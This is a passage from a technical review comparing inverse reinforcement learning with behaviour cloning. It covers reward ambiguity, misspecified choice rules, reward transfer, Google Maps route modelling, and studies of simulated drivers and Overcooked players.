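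The Bayesian method was tested on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One type of simulated agent had stopped learning before it became optimal, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less return.

### The cost of planning inside the loop

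Unlike cloning, which requires no planning, IRL in its usual form has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each proposed reward to work out how an agent would behave.

Suppose the building has 1,000 squares, with five moves available in each and one possible outcome per move. The standard planning method repeatedly updates the value of every move in every square until the values settle. If that takes 100 sweeps, planning for one reward requires 500,000 updates, and trying 1,000 rewards requires 500 million. A computer can still manage that, but if the state also records whether each of ten doors is open, there are 1,024 times as many states. Arora and Doshi list this growth in computation with problem size among the main difficulties of IRL.

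Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by changing the reward in small steps. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps the optimal policy for the current reward and checks whether it is still optimal for the next one. If it isn't, a few rounds of planning from the old policy are usually enough to find the new optimal policy. They prove that, for a uniform prior and suitably small rewards, the number of sampling steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which means on the order of a million steps for 1,000 states.

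Planning also requires the dynamics or a simulator. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that IRL methods commonly assume unlimited access to one, and that offline methods, which have no such access, struggle to evaluate behaviour missing from the recorded data. Text generation is an easy case in this respect because the next state is the text so far plus one more token, so the dynamics are known exactly and only the reward is missing.

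### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour. If every reward is the same constant, all policies have the same return, so any behaviour is optimal. If the agent acts for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every return, so behaviour doesn't change. The same addition can change behaviour when walks end, because the agent then gains by taking more steps. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, but it makes a Boltzmann-rational agent more consistent unless β is also halved.

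*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives an advance on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the additions cancel along any route.

Suppose a woman at the entrance can go straight to the kitchen for a reward of 10, or enter the corridor for a reward of 0 and then go on to the archive for 20. With γ = 0.9, the archive route is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so she prefers it. Now let Φ be 15 for the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Entering the corridor then earns 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, and going on to the archive earns 20 − 15 = 5, so the route is still worth 13.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 18. Judging by the new rewards, she seems to value the corridor highly and the archive little, but she would behave exactly the same way under all three choice rules.

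A further ambiguity arises if the reward depends on the outcome of an action. Suppose the lock on a door jams half the time. One woman gets a reward of 10 when the door opens and nothing when it jams, and another gets the reverse. Trying the door has an expected reward of 5 for both, so they will try it equally often as long as the lock keeps jamming at that rate.

Skalse and Abate prove that these last two ambiguities are the only ones that remain for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents when data is unlimited and β or α is known. All the rewards that fit rank every policy in the same order, so an observer can use any of them in the same environment with the same discount factor. An optimal agent reveals much less. If the woman is optimal, the observer learns from her choice of the archive only that its reward is above 11.1, since 0.9 × 11.1 is about 10. If an agent sometimes chooses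 the worse option, the observer can also infer how much it prefers the better one, provided that its mistakes follow the assumed rule.

### When the choice rule is wrong

People don't follow any of these rules exactly. Skalse and Abate ask which departures are harmless, meaning that every reward the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one. The answer depends on how equivalence is defined.

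An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice can be wrong about much of how the agent chooses and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies. It is enough that, in every state, the agent takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. The soft-optimal agent at the landing does not meet this condition. It goes right 64% of the time although the left-hand room is better, so the observer concludes that the right branch is better. A person who usually tries a locked cupboard before fetching the key does not meet it either.

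The conditions are much stricter if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, which matters when the acting agent must choose between second-best options. The Boltzmann assumption then tolerates only a wrong β, and the soft-optimal assumption only a wrong α. The assumption of optimality tolerates no error under either definition.

None of the three rules can guarantee a correct reward if the observer has the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong. The office example shows how this happens. Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.91, the observer assumes 0.9, and Φ for the corridor is 1,000 instead of 15. Entering the corridor then gives a reward of 900, and going on to the archive gives −980. At 0.9 the route is worth 900 − 882 = 18, so this reward fits her choice of the archive and the observer accepts it. At her actual discount factor of 0.91, the route is worth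 only 8.2, less than the 10 for the kitchen, so under this reward she should have gone to the kitchen.

A prior that favours small rewards would make such an extreme reward very improbable, whereas the theorem treats all rewards alike. The same caution applies to another of their results, that a tiny change in the observed policy can completely change the inferred reward. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent. An agent that goes left 50.1% of the time is nearly impossible to tell apart from one that goes left 49.9% of the time, although their preferences are opposite. However, in experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong choice rules did lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the rules became more accurate.

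### Preferences and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both an agent's reward function and its choice rule, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

Different pairs of reward and choice rule can produce exactly the same actions. If a woman tries a locked cupboard before she fetches the key, the natural explanation is that she wants what is inside and keeps forgetting about the lock. She may also be perfectly rational and enjoy rattling locked doors, or have no preferences at all and follow a fixed routine. Or she may want to avoid what is in the cupboard but be so irrational that she always does the opposite of what would serve her.

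Armstrong and Mindermann show that the natural explanation need not be the simplest. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. The programs for "she has a fixed routine" and "she is rational and her reward is for doing exactly this" each contain a description of her behaviour and a line or two more. The program for the natural explanation can't be much shorter, because her behaviour follows from it, which makes it a description of her behaviour too. It may well be longer, since it has to describe both her wishes and how her memory works.

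We can forecast her usual walk without knowing which of these explanations is right, but a helper needs to know. If she is forgetful, the helper should hand her the key. Handing it over would spoil her fun if she likes rattling doors, and would harm her if she wants to avoid what is in the cupboard.

### Information from outside the record

The responses to these results all add something that a single agent's behaviour in a single environment doesn't contain. They differ in what they add and how easy it is to obtain.

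Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that observing soft-optimal agents with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. In the office example, when γ is 0.9, the archive route is worth 18 under both the original reward and the version with Φ = 15. When γ is 0.5, it is worth 10 under the original, the same as the kitchen, and 16 under the shaped version. A record of the woman's choices on a day when she is more impatient would therefore distinguish the two rewards. The proof doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because it assumes that the choice rule is known.

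Another approach replaces the choice rule with a limit on how badly each person does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) starts from several imperfect people and a declared maximum for the return that each one loses. The observer discards any rewards under which someone would have lost more than their maximum, and keeps the rest. Suppose there are three rooms whose rewards add up to 1. One person always goes to room A and loses at most 0.1, and another always goes to room B and loses at most 0.2. The observer keeps rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, because the first person would lose nothing and the second would lose 0.2. The observer discards rewards of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, because the person who goes to A would lose 0.4.

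Adding people can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can narrow towards the right rewards even if nobody behaves close to optimally, provided that the imperfect behaviour is varied enough. They also construct cases in which a maximum entropy method and a ranking-based method keep a fixed error but theirs does not. However, somebody has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward. Equal rewards for all three rooms also pass every test, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

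If the observer knows what the agent wants, it can infer the agent's irrationality instead. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, do this for drivers who don't notice everything on the road. In their model, a driver picks a few objects to pay attention to, weighing their usefulness against the effort of keeping them in mind, and then plans as if the others weren't there. Each driver also has a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. For every set of objects the driver might have noticed, the method calculates how probable the recorded route would be. It then finds the biases that make the whole record most probable.

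In a simulation, 1,000 drivers each made 125 trips on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice. The estimates from these trips were accurate for the drivers' bias about cones but less accurate for their bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times that for hitting a cone, so drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias affected their routes less. The dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

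*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the choice rule. It assumes a collection of tasks for which the observer has both examples of behaviour and the true rewards of a sample of states. One network turns a task's examples of behaviour into a list of numbers, and a second network uses these numbers to predict the reward of a given state. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction over all the tasks. For a new task, the networks can infer the reward from behaviour alone, without planning, although using that reward to choose actions still takes planning or reinforcement learning.

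This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the known rewards show how behaviour relates to preferences. If people in the training data regularly reach for things they don't want, the network can learn that. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average reward given the behaviour, which is the same average that Ramachandran and Amir recommend acting on. The main condition is that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

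They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, and scored each final policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it closed. In one test, the arm had to pick up and place an object, but the examples only showed it reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods scored zero or less, as expected, because they copy the demonstrated motion.

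In a harder test, the arm circled a point that was not the goal. The method still scored 0.93 on a simple reaching task with all the data, but 0.50 with only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. For picking and placing, the same reduction lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the arm might go, the networks sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong places, and the policy moved the arm there.

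The simulator in these experiments supplied the exact rewards. For people, researchers have to find out the rewards, which in the office building could mean asking a few hundred visitors where they are going before recording their walks. A network trained on those walks could then infer the goal of the woman who always tries the cupboard first, as long as enough of the visitors were forgetful in the same way.

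## When the two approaches agree and when they diverge

At the fork, cloning and maximum causal entropy IRL both gave a 70% probability of turning left. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that this agreement is not a coincidence.

Take any set of policies and fit one of them to a record by log loss, as in behaviour cloning. Now turn every policy π in the set into a reward function

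R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

and run IRL over these rewards, assuming a soft-optimal agent. Both procedures select the same policy, whatever the record and the dynamics. As before, α is the weight on randomness in the agent's choice rule (the paper writes it as β). The policies must give every action some minimum probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Why the two fits coincide

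This form of IRL looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best possible. Its loss is

J*(R) − average recorded return

where J*(R) is the highest expected return, including the bonus for randomness, that any policy could achieve under R.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where a soft-optimal agent values a state at α log Σ exp(R(s, a)/α), summing over actions. If R is α log π, the sum becomes Σ π(a | s), which is 1, so every final state is worth log 1 = 0. At the step before, all possible futures are worth the same, so the calculation gives 0 again, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore has no reason to look ahead. It takes each action with probability exp(R/α), which is π(a | s), the original policy. J* is also 0, so the IRL loss reduces to the average total of −α log π, which is α times the log loss of a trajectory.

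At the fork, with α = 1, the rewards are log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for left and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for right. Their exponentials are 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent reproduces the observed choice frequencies exactly. The average recorded reward is −0.61 and the IRL loss is 0.61, the same as the cloned policy's log loss. If both rewards were 0, J* would be log 2 and the loss would be 0.69, the same as for the coin flip.

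A reward that can be any function of state and action does not improve the forecast. The logarithm of the best-fitting policy is always one of the candidate rewards, and no other candidate fits better. IRL therefore does a lot of planning to reach the policy that cloning finds directly.

### What a restricted reward adds

The theorem also has a version that starts from the rewards. If the observer allows only certain reward functions, IRL amounts to cloning restricted to the soft-optimal policies for those rewards. In a building with 1,000 squares and five moves, a policy table has 4,000 free numbers. A reward made up of a penalty per step and a value for each of three rooms has four. IRL can gain here because the observer supplies only a short list of things the agent might want. The floor plan then turns the four reward numbers into a probability for every move in every square, including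 squares that nobody crossed during the recording.

Restricting the allowed rewards can also prevent IRL from reproducing a simple policy. For example, always keeping a hand on the right-hand wall is a simple policy, but no combination of step costs and room values reproduces it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when a simple reward explains behaviour that is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy is simple and none of the allowed rewards produces it.

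With restricted rewards, IRL and maximum likelihood are exactly equivalent on a finite record only if the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose a woman tries a door with an unreliable lock on 10 mornings out of 20 and goes to the kitchen on the others. The lock works half the time, but by luck it opened on 7 of her 10 attempts. If the only reward is for getting through the door, IRL fits a policy that gets through on 35% of mornings, as she did, which requires trying the door on 70% of them. Maximum likelihood uses only her choices and fits 50%. In a long record, the luck averages out and the two methods agree. On a short one, maximum likelihood is safer here, but with random dynamics its loss can have several local minima, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can always find the lowest.

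### How many recordings each approach needs

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares the data requirements of cloning and adversarial imitation, a close relative of IRL. In adversarial imitation, the learner repeatedly looks for the reward under which the recorded agent outperforms it most, then improves its own policy under that reward. The learner doesn't need the true rewards, but it has to act in the environment to learn the dynamics.

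Let ε be the largest acceptable loss of return, on a scale where the total reward is at most 1, and let σ² be the variance of that total. Let A be the logarithm of the number of policies in the cloning class, and B the logarithm of the number of allowed rewards. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the numbers of recordings that guarantee success are:

| Modelled agent | Dynamics | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
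|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | σ²A/ε² | σ²B/ε² |
| Deterministic | Random | A/ε | σ²B/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | A/ε | B/ε |

Suppose that ε is 0.05 and σ² is 0.25. If the agent acts randomly and has a complicated policy (A = 1,000) but a simple reward (B = 10), cloning needs on the order of 100,000 recordings and adversarial imitation 1,000. If the agent instead follows a simple fixed routine (A = 10) in a building full of unreliable locks, cloning needs about 200 recordings, while adversarial imitation still needs 1,000. Cloning only has to match the agent's actions, so whether the locks happened to open doesn't affect the result. Adversarial imitation has to match how often the agent reaches each place, and chance distorts those frequencies in a short record.

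The learner needs fewer recordings, but it must make its own trial runs, and it needs more of them when the dynamics are more complex. A robot can make these runs in a simulator, but a helper that sees the building only through a camera can't make them.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on simulated bodies, with 64 expert recordings for each. On a humanoid, the expert's return was 5,885, their method's 5,816 and cloning's 343. On a one-legged hopper, the gap between their method and cloning was much smaller, at 3,451 against 2,857. Two earlier adversarial methods that also used trial runs reached only 1,614 and 2,014 on the humanoid, so trial runs alone don't explain the result. Their method also builds an explicit model of the dynamics, which probably helped. These returns don't show which method would better predict the expert's next movement.

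Knowing the dynamics can also prevent the exponential growth of errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found in some continuous control problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL avoids this growth if the true reward is among the allowed ones and the record is large enough to estimate average rewards well. This guarantee also concerns lost return.

### Blocking a branch

So far the environment has stayed the same. Now suppose there is a barrier halfway along the left branch, and the agent knows about it. A walk that reaches the barrier ends there and earns nothing.

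If the cloned policy's input doesn't show the barrier, it still gives left a probability of 70%. If the input does show it, the state is unlike anything in the record, and the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. IRL can plan around the barrier, but the answer depends on which reward it recovered. These three rewards all fit the original record equally well, with α = 1:

| Recovered reward | Right turns before | Right turns after |
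|---|---|---|
| Low room values: 1.85 for the left-hand room, 1 for the right-hand room | 30% | 73% |
| High room values: 10.85 for the left-hand room, 10 for the right-hand room | 30% | over 99% |
| Turning: 0.85 for turning left, nothing for either room | 30% | 30% |

The high room values give 9 more than the low ones for reaching any room. Every recorded walk ended in a room, so this difference doesn't show in the record. The turning reward comes from potential shaping, and with the barrier in place, the agent never incurs the later deduction that would cancel its reward for turning left. Shaping is harmless only under the dynamics that produced the record. The α log π reward has the same weakness because it attaches value to the turn itself.

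Sealing the left branch at the fork would remove the disagreement, since the agent could only go right. If a third branch were added that led to a new room, the observer could not infer that room's value from the record unless they had described the rooms by features such as their size or whether they have a coffee machine. A cloned policy that scores each branch by the same features could also make a prediction about the new branch.

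If the third branch is another way to the left-hand room, the low room values predict 41% for each of the two routes there and 18% for the right-hand room. The 18% is implausible, because an agent that turns right whenever it is carrying post would still turn right on 30% of its visits, however many corridors led to the other room. The error comes from the choice rule, which treats the two routes as unrelated options. Transport researchers have the same problem with routes that share roads, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews several corrections.

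In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) start from their earlier result that, for agents that act forever, a reward transfers exactly to a broad range of new dynamics only if the observer has identified it up to an added constant. The observer can do this by restricting the reward to depend only on the state, or by adding a second environment, as in Cao and colleagues' result.

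Adding a second environment can fail to identify an agent's reward when the observer has recordings instead of the exact policies. In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 whenever it is in one of two states, but in both environments its actions have almost no effect on where it goes next, so a reward with the wrong sign explains its behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the actions do work, a policy planned with the reversed reward loses about 4.8, on a scale where earning 1 at every step would add up to 10. The paper therefore measures how different the environments are. Recordings from two sufficiently different environments can guarantee approximate transfer to any dynamics, whereas recordings from a single environment support transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

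### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A robot that has to act often can't arrange a second environment, so it must decide using the information it has. Suppose it must take one of the two branches on the agent's behalf, with the barrier in place. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups by how they would make this choice.

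Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour and use it as if it were the right one. The robot goes left if it happened to recover the turning reward, and right otherwise. Most ordinary IRL works this way, and Lazzati and Metelli cite experiments in which the results generalised badly.

A worst-case method minimises the largest possible loss. Going left could lose 10 if the high room values are correct, and going right could lose at most 0.85, so a robot that must commit to one branch goes right. The method needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise every choice could lose an unlimited amount. It can also be too cautious, and the calculation is generally hard.

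An average-case method gives each reward a probability, say 80% for turning, 19% for the low room values and 1% for the high ones. Going left is then worth 0.68 on average and going right 0.29, so the robot goes left. A forecaster with the same probabilities would instead average the three predictions and expect the agent to turn right 39% of the time.

The average depends heavily on the prior, and a prior that seems neutral may not be. Ramachandran and Amir's method can use a prior that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour, because more of the rewards in that range lead to those policies. They construct priors that give every relevant policy the same weight by limiting the values of states and actions instead of the rewards.

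With these priors, the average of all the rewards that fit, which they call the *reward centroid*, has a simple formula. For a soft-optimal agent whose record covers every state, it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

after rescaling. For a Boltzmann-rational agent it is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the most likely action's probability, which gives 0 for left and −0.85 for right at the fork. For an optimal agent it is 1 for the action the agent takes in a visited state and 0 for the others. The observer can estimate all three from the record without any planning.

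The soft-optimal centroid is the same reward as in the equivalence theorem. In the original environment, it can't predict the agent's actions better than the cloned policy does, and in a new one it mainly favours repeating the old actions. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an agent on a 10 × 10 grid, then used its centroid to plan on a second grid where every action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The new policy largely repeated the agent's original actions, although these now led the other way. At the blocked branch, planning with the centroid would likewise send most walkers into the barrier.

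That answer is reasonable if the observer has no idea what the agent might want, which is the case the method is designed for. In an office building, though, we know that people generally care more about reaching rooms than about turning left, and a prior that leaves this out omits our most useful information.

### Route recommendation in Google Maps

IRL can make good use of such knowledge when modelling drivers, because the destination is known and the road map supplies the dynamics. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) recovered a reward for the worldwide road network. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one. The network has 200 million states, and the training set has 110 million recorded routes. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and the final training run took 1.4 years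 of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

The main reason to learn a reward here is that destinations vary from trip to trip. The best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a complete table of policies would need separate entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations. One table of rewards works for all of them, because only the destination changes. Google can also calculate the rewards in advance, then use a fast route-search program to find each route.

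Barnes and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Their baseline was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, it rose from about 45% to 56%, a relative gain of 24.1%, but only in nine test cities. They did not test a cloned policy, so these figures show only that IRL beat a hand-tuned system.

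The form of the reward mattered more than the IRL algorithm. In the test cities, four algorithms matched 42–46% of car routes with a simple linear reward, and 47–50% when the reward combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment. The best algorithm assumed that drivers weigh all routes over the next ten steps and take the best route after that. It was only slightly more accurate than the next best, but trained 70% faster than the maximum entropy method.

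Some of those adjustments correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, where Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly use the road, so IRL gave that segment a large positive reward. This is fine for recommending routes today, but if the owner started locking the gate, the system would keep favouring routes through it until somebody corrected the map or new recordings came in.

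The rewards were also partly specific to each region. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and accuracy fell when they used one region's model in another. A reward that transfers to any destination within a region may therefore not transfer to other regions.

Later work has not settled how well such rewards predict the effects of a change to the roads. Tran and colleagues, whose review covers research up to August 2026, find good evidence that the methods can plan on large networks and learn from incomplete trips, but little evidence that they can handle real interventions or transfer between networks. A road closure also diverts cars onto other roads and slows traffic there, so a forecast needs a model of congestion as well as a reward.

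## What direct comparisons have found

Proofs can establish how much data a method needs when its assumptions hold, but real agents break those assumptions in ways nobody can fully predict. Three studies have instead tested reward-based models and behaviour models on the same agents. Which type performed better differs between studies, mostly because the researchers gave the competing models different things to work with.

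### A merge in front of another driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, simulated a robot car on a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left while a human driver comes up from behind. It can let the driver pass and then change lanes, or pull out in front, in which case the driver slows down to make room. Pulling out earns a higher reward because the robot loses less time. But to find that plan, the robot has to predict that its move will change what the driver does.

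The "driver" was a program that planned five steps ahead to maximise a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from the other car, its progress and the smoothness of its steering. It also had access to the robot's planned moves.

The study compared three learners. The reward-based model used the right features and planning method, and only had to infer the weights by IRL. The behaviour model was a neural network that predicted the driver's moves from both cars' recent history, their current positions and the robot's plan. The third learner had no model of the driver and learned to steer by trial and error, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

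Before any interaction, the first two models learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road. They made almost the same predictions, but the robot planned differently with each. The network had learned from a driver with nobody to react to, so its predictions barely changed with the robot's plan, and the robot waited. The reward-based model included a preference for keeping clear of other cars, so it predicted that the driver would make room, and the robot pulled out from the start.

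More data alone did not make the network match the reward-based model. Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed showed only mild reactions, and the network did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. Letting the robot collect its own data, an approach similar to DAgger, also failed. The robot never pulled out in front, so it never recorded a driver making room and kept waiting. The network caught up only when its training data also included recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, and it still needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based model. PPO used several orders of magnitude more data than either and still performed much worse, though it also had to learn how the cars move, which was built into the other two methods.

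The reward-based model succeeded partly through good design and partly through luck. Recordings of a driver alone on the road contain no evidence about how strongly that driver avoids other cars, but the fit happened to leave a non-zero weight on avoiding them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point, and no reactions in the later data, their reward-based robot would have got stuck in the same way as the others.

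### Wrong predictions that gave good plans

So far the reward-based model had the right form. The researchers then altered the driver in eight ways that the model didn't allow for. For example, one driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one stopped in panic when a car came close behind, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based model did better at first with every driver. Even with the recordings of optimal driving, the network eventually matched it in most cases but never did better.

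The reward-based model helped the robot with the aggressive driver by wrongly predicting that the driver would slow down a lot. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the false prediction made pulling out seem worthwhile within those steps. Pulling out was not worthwhile that soon, but it benefited the robot later.

Suppose that if the robot pulls out, it loses 2 units of reward over the next few steps if the driver doesn't slow down and gains 1 if the driver does. Either way, it gains 5 afterwards, once the road is clear. A short-sighted planner that correctly predicts the driver won't slow down calculates −2 and waits. If it wrongly predicts the driver will slow down, it calculates +1, pulls out and ends up with 3 (−2 + 5). The short-sightedness and the wrong forecast cancel out here, but in another task they could just as well make each other worse.

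The researchers also tested the models trained with the original driver on the altered ones, without retraining. The reward-based model generally did better. Some of the altered drivers were slower and left plenty of room, so the reward-based model's usual plan earned more reward than before. The network's predictions got worse because the situations were unfamiliar. Two of the altered drivers behaved so much like the original that neither model's performance dropped.

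These results all come from one task with simulated drivers. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move over. Almost any forecast led to the right plan, so the researchers designed a new task in which the driver's reaction mattered. They expect that, in general, a behaviour model with the right data would eventually perform best.

The gap between accurate and useful models also appears beyond this merge. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, looked for it in highway driving and in handing over an object. They built eight simulated drivers and six simulated givers, most fitted to recordings of people, and trained a robot with each. They then tested every robot with a second set of models based on separate recordings. Common measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's did not reliably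 identify the model that trained the best robot.

On average, vehicles that accelerated at random matched the human distributions of speed, acceleration and spacing more closely than three rule-based drivers did, even though the random vehicles had crash rates above 90% and the rule-based ones almost never crashed. A cloned driver came closest of all, with a crash rate of 63%. Jiang and colleagues also report that a robot can do better after training against the wrong distribution of behaviour than against the true one. These robots were tested with simulated partners too, so we don't know which would have done best with people.

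### The commuter who takes the slower route

People, like the altered drivers, depart from the model's assumptions in consistent ways. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four mornings in a row. Most of us would expect her to take route A again on the fifth morning, but a Boltzmann-rational model that knows the route lengths still predicts B.

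The model can't learn from the four mornings because it treats each choice as a separate draw. The probability of each choice depends only on the routes' rewards, which the observer already knows. If the rewards are 2 for route B, 1 for A and 0 for C, and β = 1, the probability of A is 24% every morning, including the fifth.

An observer who didn't know the reward could conclude that she likes something about route A, perhaps the view. That would correct the forecast, but it might mistake a habit for a preference, as with the woman who keeps trying the locked cupboard. In many tasks the aim is also clear, and there is no hidden preference to find.

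Laidlaw and Dragan attach the probabilities to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Under this *Boltzmann policy distribution*, a person draws one policy, with higher-return policies being more likely, and then sticks to it. Every action is therefore evidence about which policy the person has. To forecast the next action, the observer averages the policies' predictions, weighting each policy by how well it fits the actions so far.

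Suppose there are only three policies, each of which takes its usual route on 90% of mornings and each of the other two routes on 5%. If we judge a policy by its average score per walk, the one that favours B starts with a probability of 62%, the one that favours A with 27% and the one that favours C with 11%. The forecast for route A is then 28% on the first morning, 79% after she has taken it once, and 90% after she has taken it four times.

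The real distribution covers every possible policy, which is too many to list. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the state and a list of random numbers, z, and returns the probability of each action. Each value of z gives a different policy. Training favours both high returns and variety, because favouring returns alone would make every z produce the same optimal policy. A second network measures the variety by learning to distinguish these policies from policies drawn without regard to reward, and the first network is penalised when they are easy to distinguish.

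In a small test, an agent walked back and forth around an obstacle to fetch apples, and z consisted of two numbers. After training, one number set the side on which the agent passed the obstacle on the way out, and the other set the side on the way back. A few observed moves were enough to infer the agent's usual side. This z resembles a behaviour embedding, except that training the policy network required no recorded trajectories and no encoder.

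### Predicting and helping people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on the game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They had recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens, each game lasting about three minutes. The aim of the game is known, so the reward-based models used its reward function and no human data. The cloned model learned from a separate set of human recordings.

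In all three kitchens, neither the Boltzmann-rational model nor a policy that had learned to play optimally with a copy of itself predicted people's next actions better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as behaviour cloning did.

To get that result, the researchers drew 50,000 policies from the distribution and recorded a game with each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. The transformer could adapt to a new person during a single game. For example, when a player kept making the same poor move at the same spot, the transformer started predicting that move, while the Boltzmann-rational model kept predicting the better one. Estimating z explicitly worked less well.

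Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model can beat chance by predicting pauses. Laidlaw and Dragan demonstrated this with a transformer trained on random policies, with no information about the reward. It rivalled cloning on the full record but predicted badly once they removed the pauses. The Boltzmann-rational model improved without the pauses, so it had failed partly because it predicted too few of them. On the remaining moves, it still did worse than the policy distribution, which was slightly less accurate than cloning.

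The researchers also set β to 10 for both reward-based models, because the models earned almost nothing in the game at lower values. They did not fit β to the human recordings, though doing so might have helped the Boltzmann-rational model.

A smaller experiment in the appendix is perhaps the fairest test of what the reward contributes. An untrained network learned to imitate each player during the game, so it had the same human data as the policy distribution. The network generally predicted worse than the policy distribution, particularly without hand-designed inputs. Knowing the reward evidently replaced much of the human data that cloning needs, though using it required a simulator and a lot of computation.

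In the second half of the study, the researchers trained robot cooks with each model as a partner, then paired them with a stand-in for a human player, cloned from held-out recordings. Cooks trained with the Boltzmann-rational partner tended to do poorly. Those trained with partners from the policy distribution did consistently better and came close to a cook trained with a cloned human, though they sometimes fell short of it, notably in the kitchen where the players must depend on each other.

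Letting the cook remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference to the results, although it should have helped the cook adapt to that partner. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are hard to train. Their first attempt performed badly, so they gave the cook a summary from a network that had already learned to predict actions, and doubled the number of training rounds. The stand-in was a single policy fitted to many people's play, so it may also have had few distinctive patterns to adapt to.

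### Behaviour as a program

A habit such as always taking route A is easy to write as a rule. Jha and colleagues build on this with an algorithm called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). A language model reads the record of an agent's actions and writes 30 Python programs that might have produced it. Each program names one action for each situation. ROTE assumes that the agent takes that action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random, and it weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

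P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(aᵢ | oᵢ, program)

Here oᵢ is the situation at step i as the program receives it, and the prior P(program) is the probability the language model assigned to the program's text. The forecast is a weighted vote of the programs.

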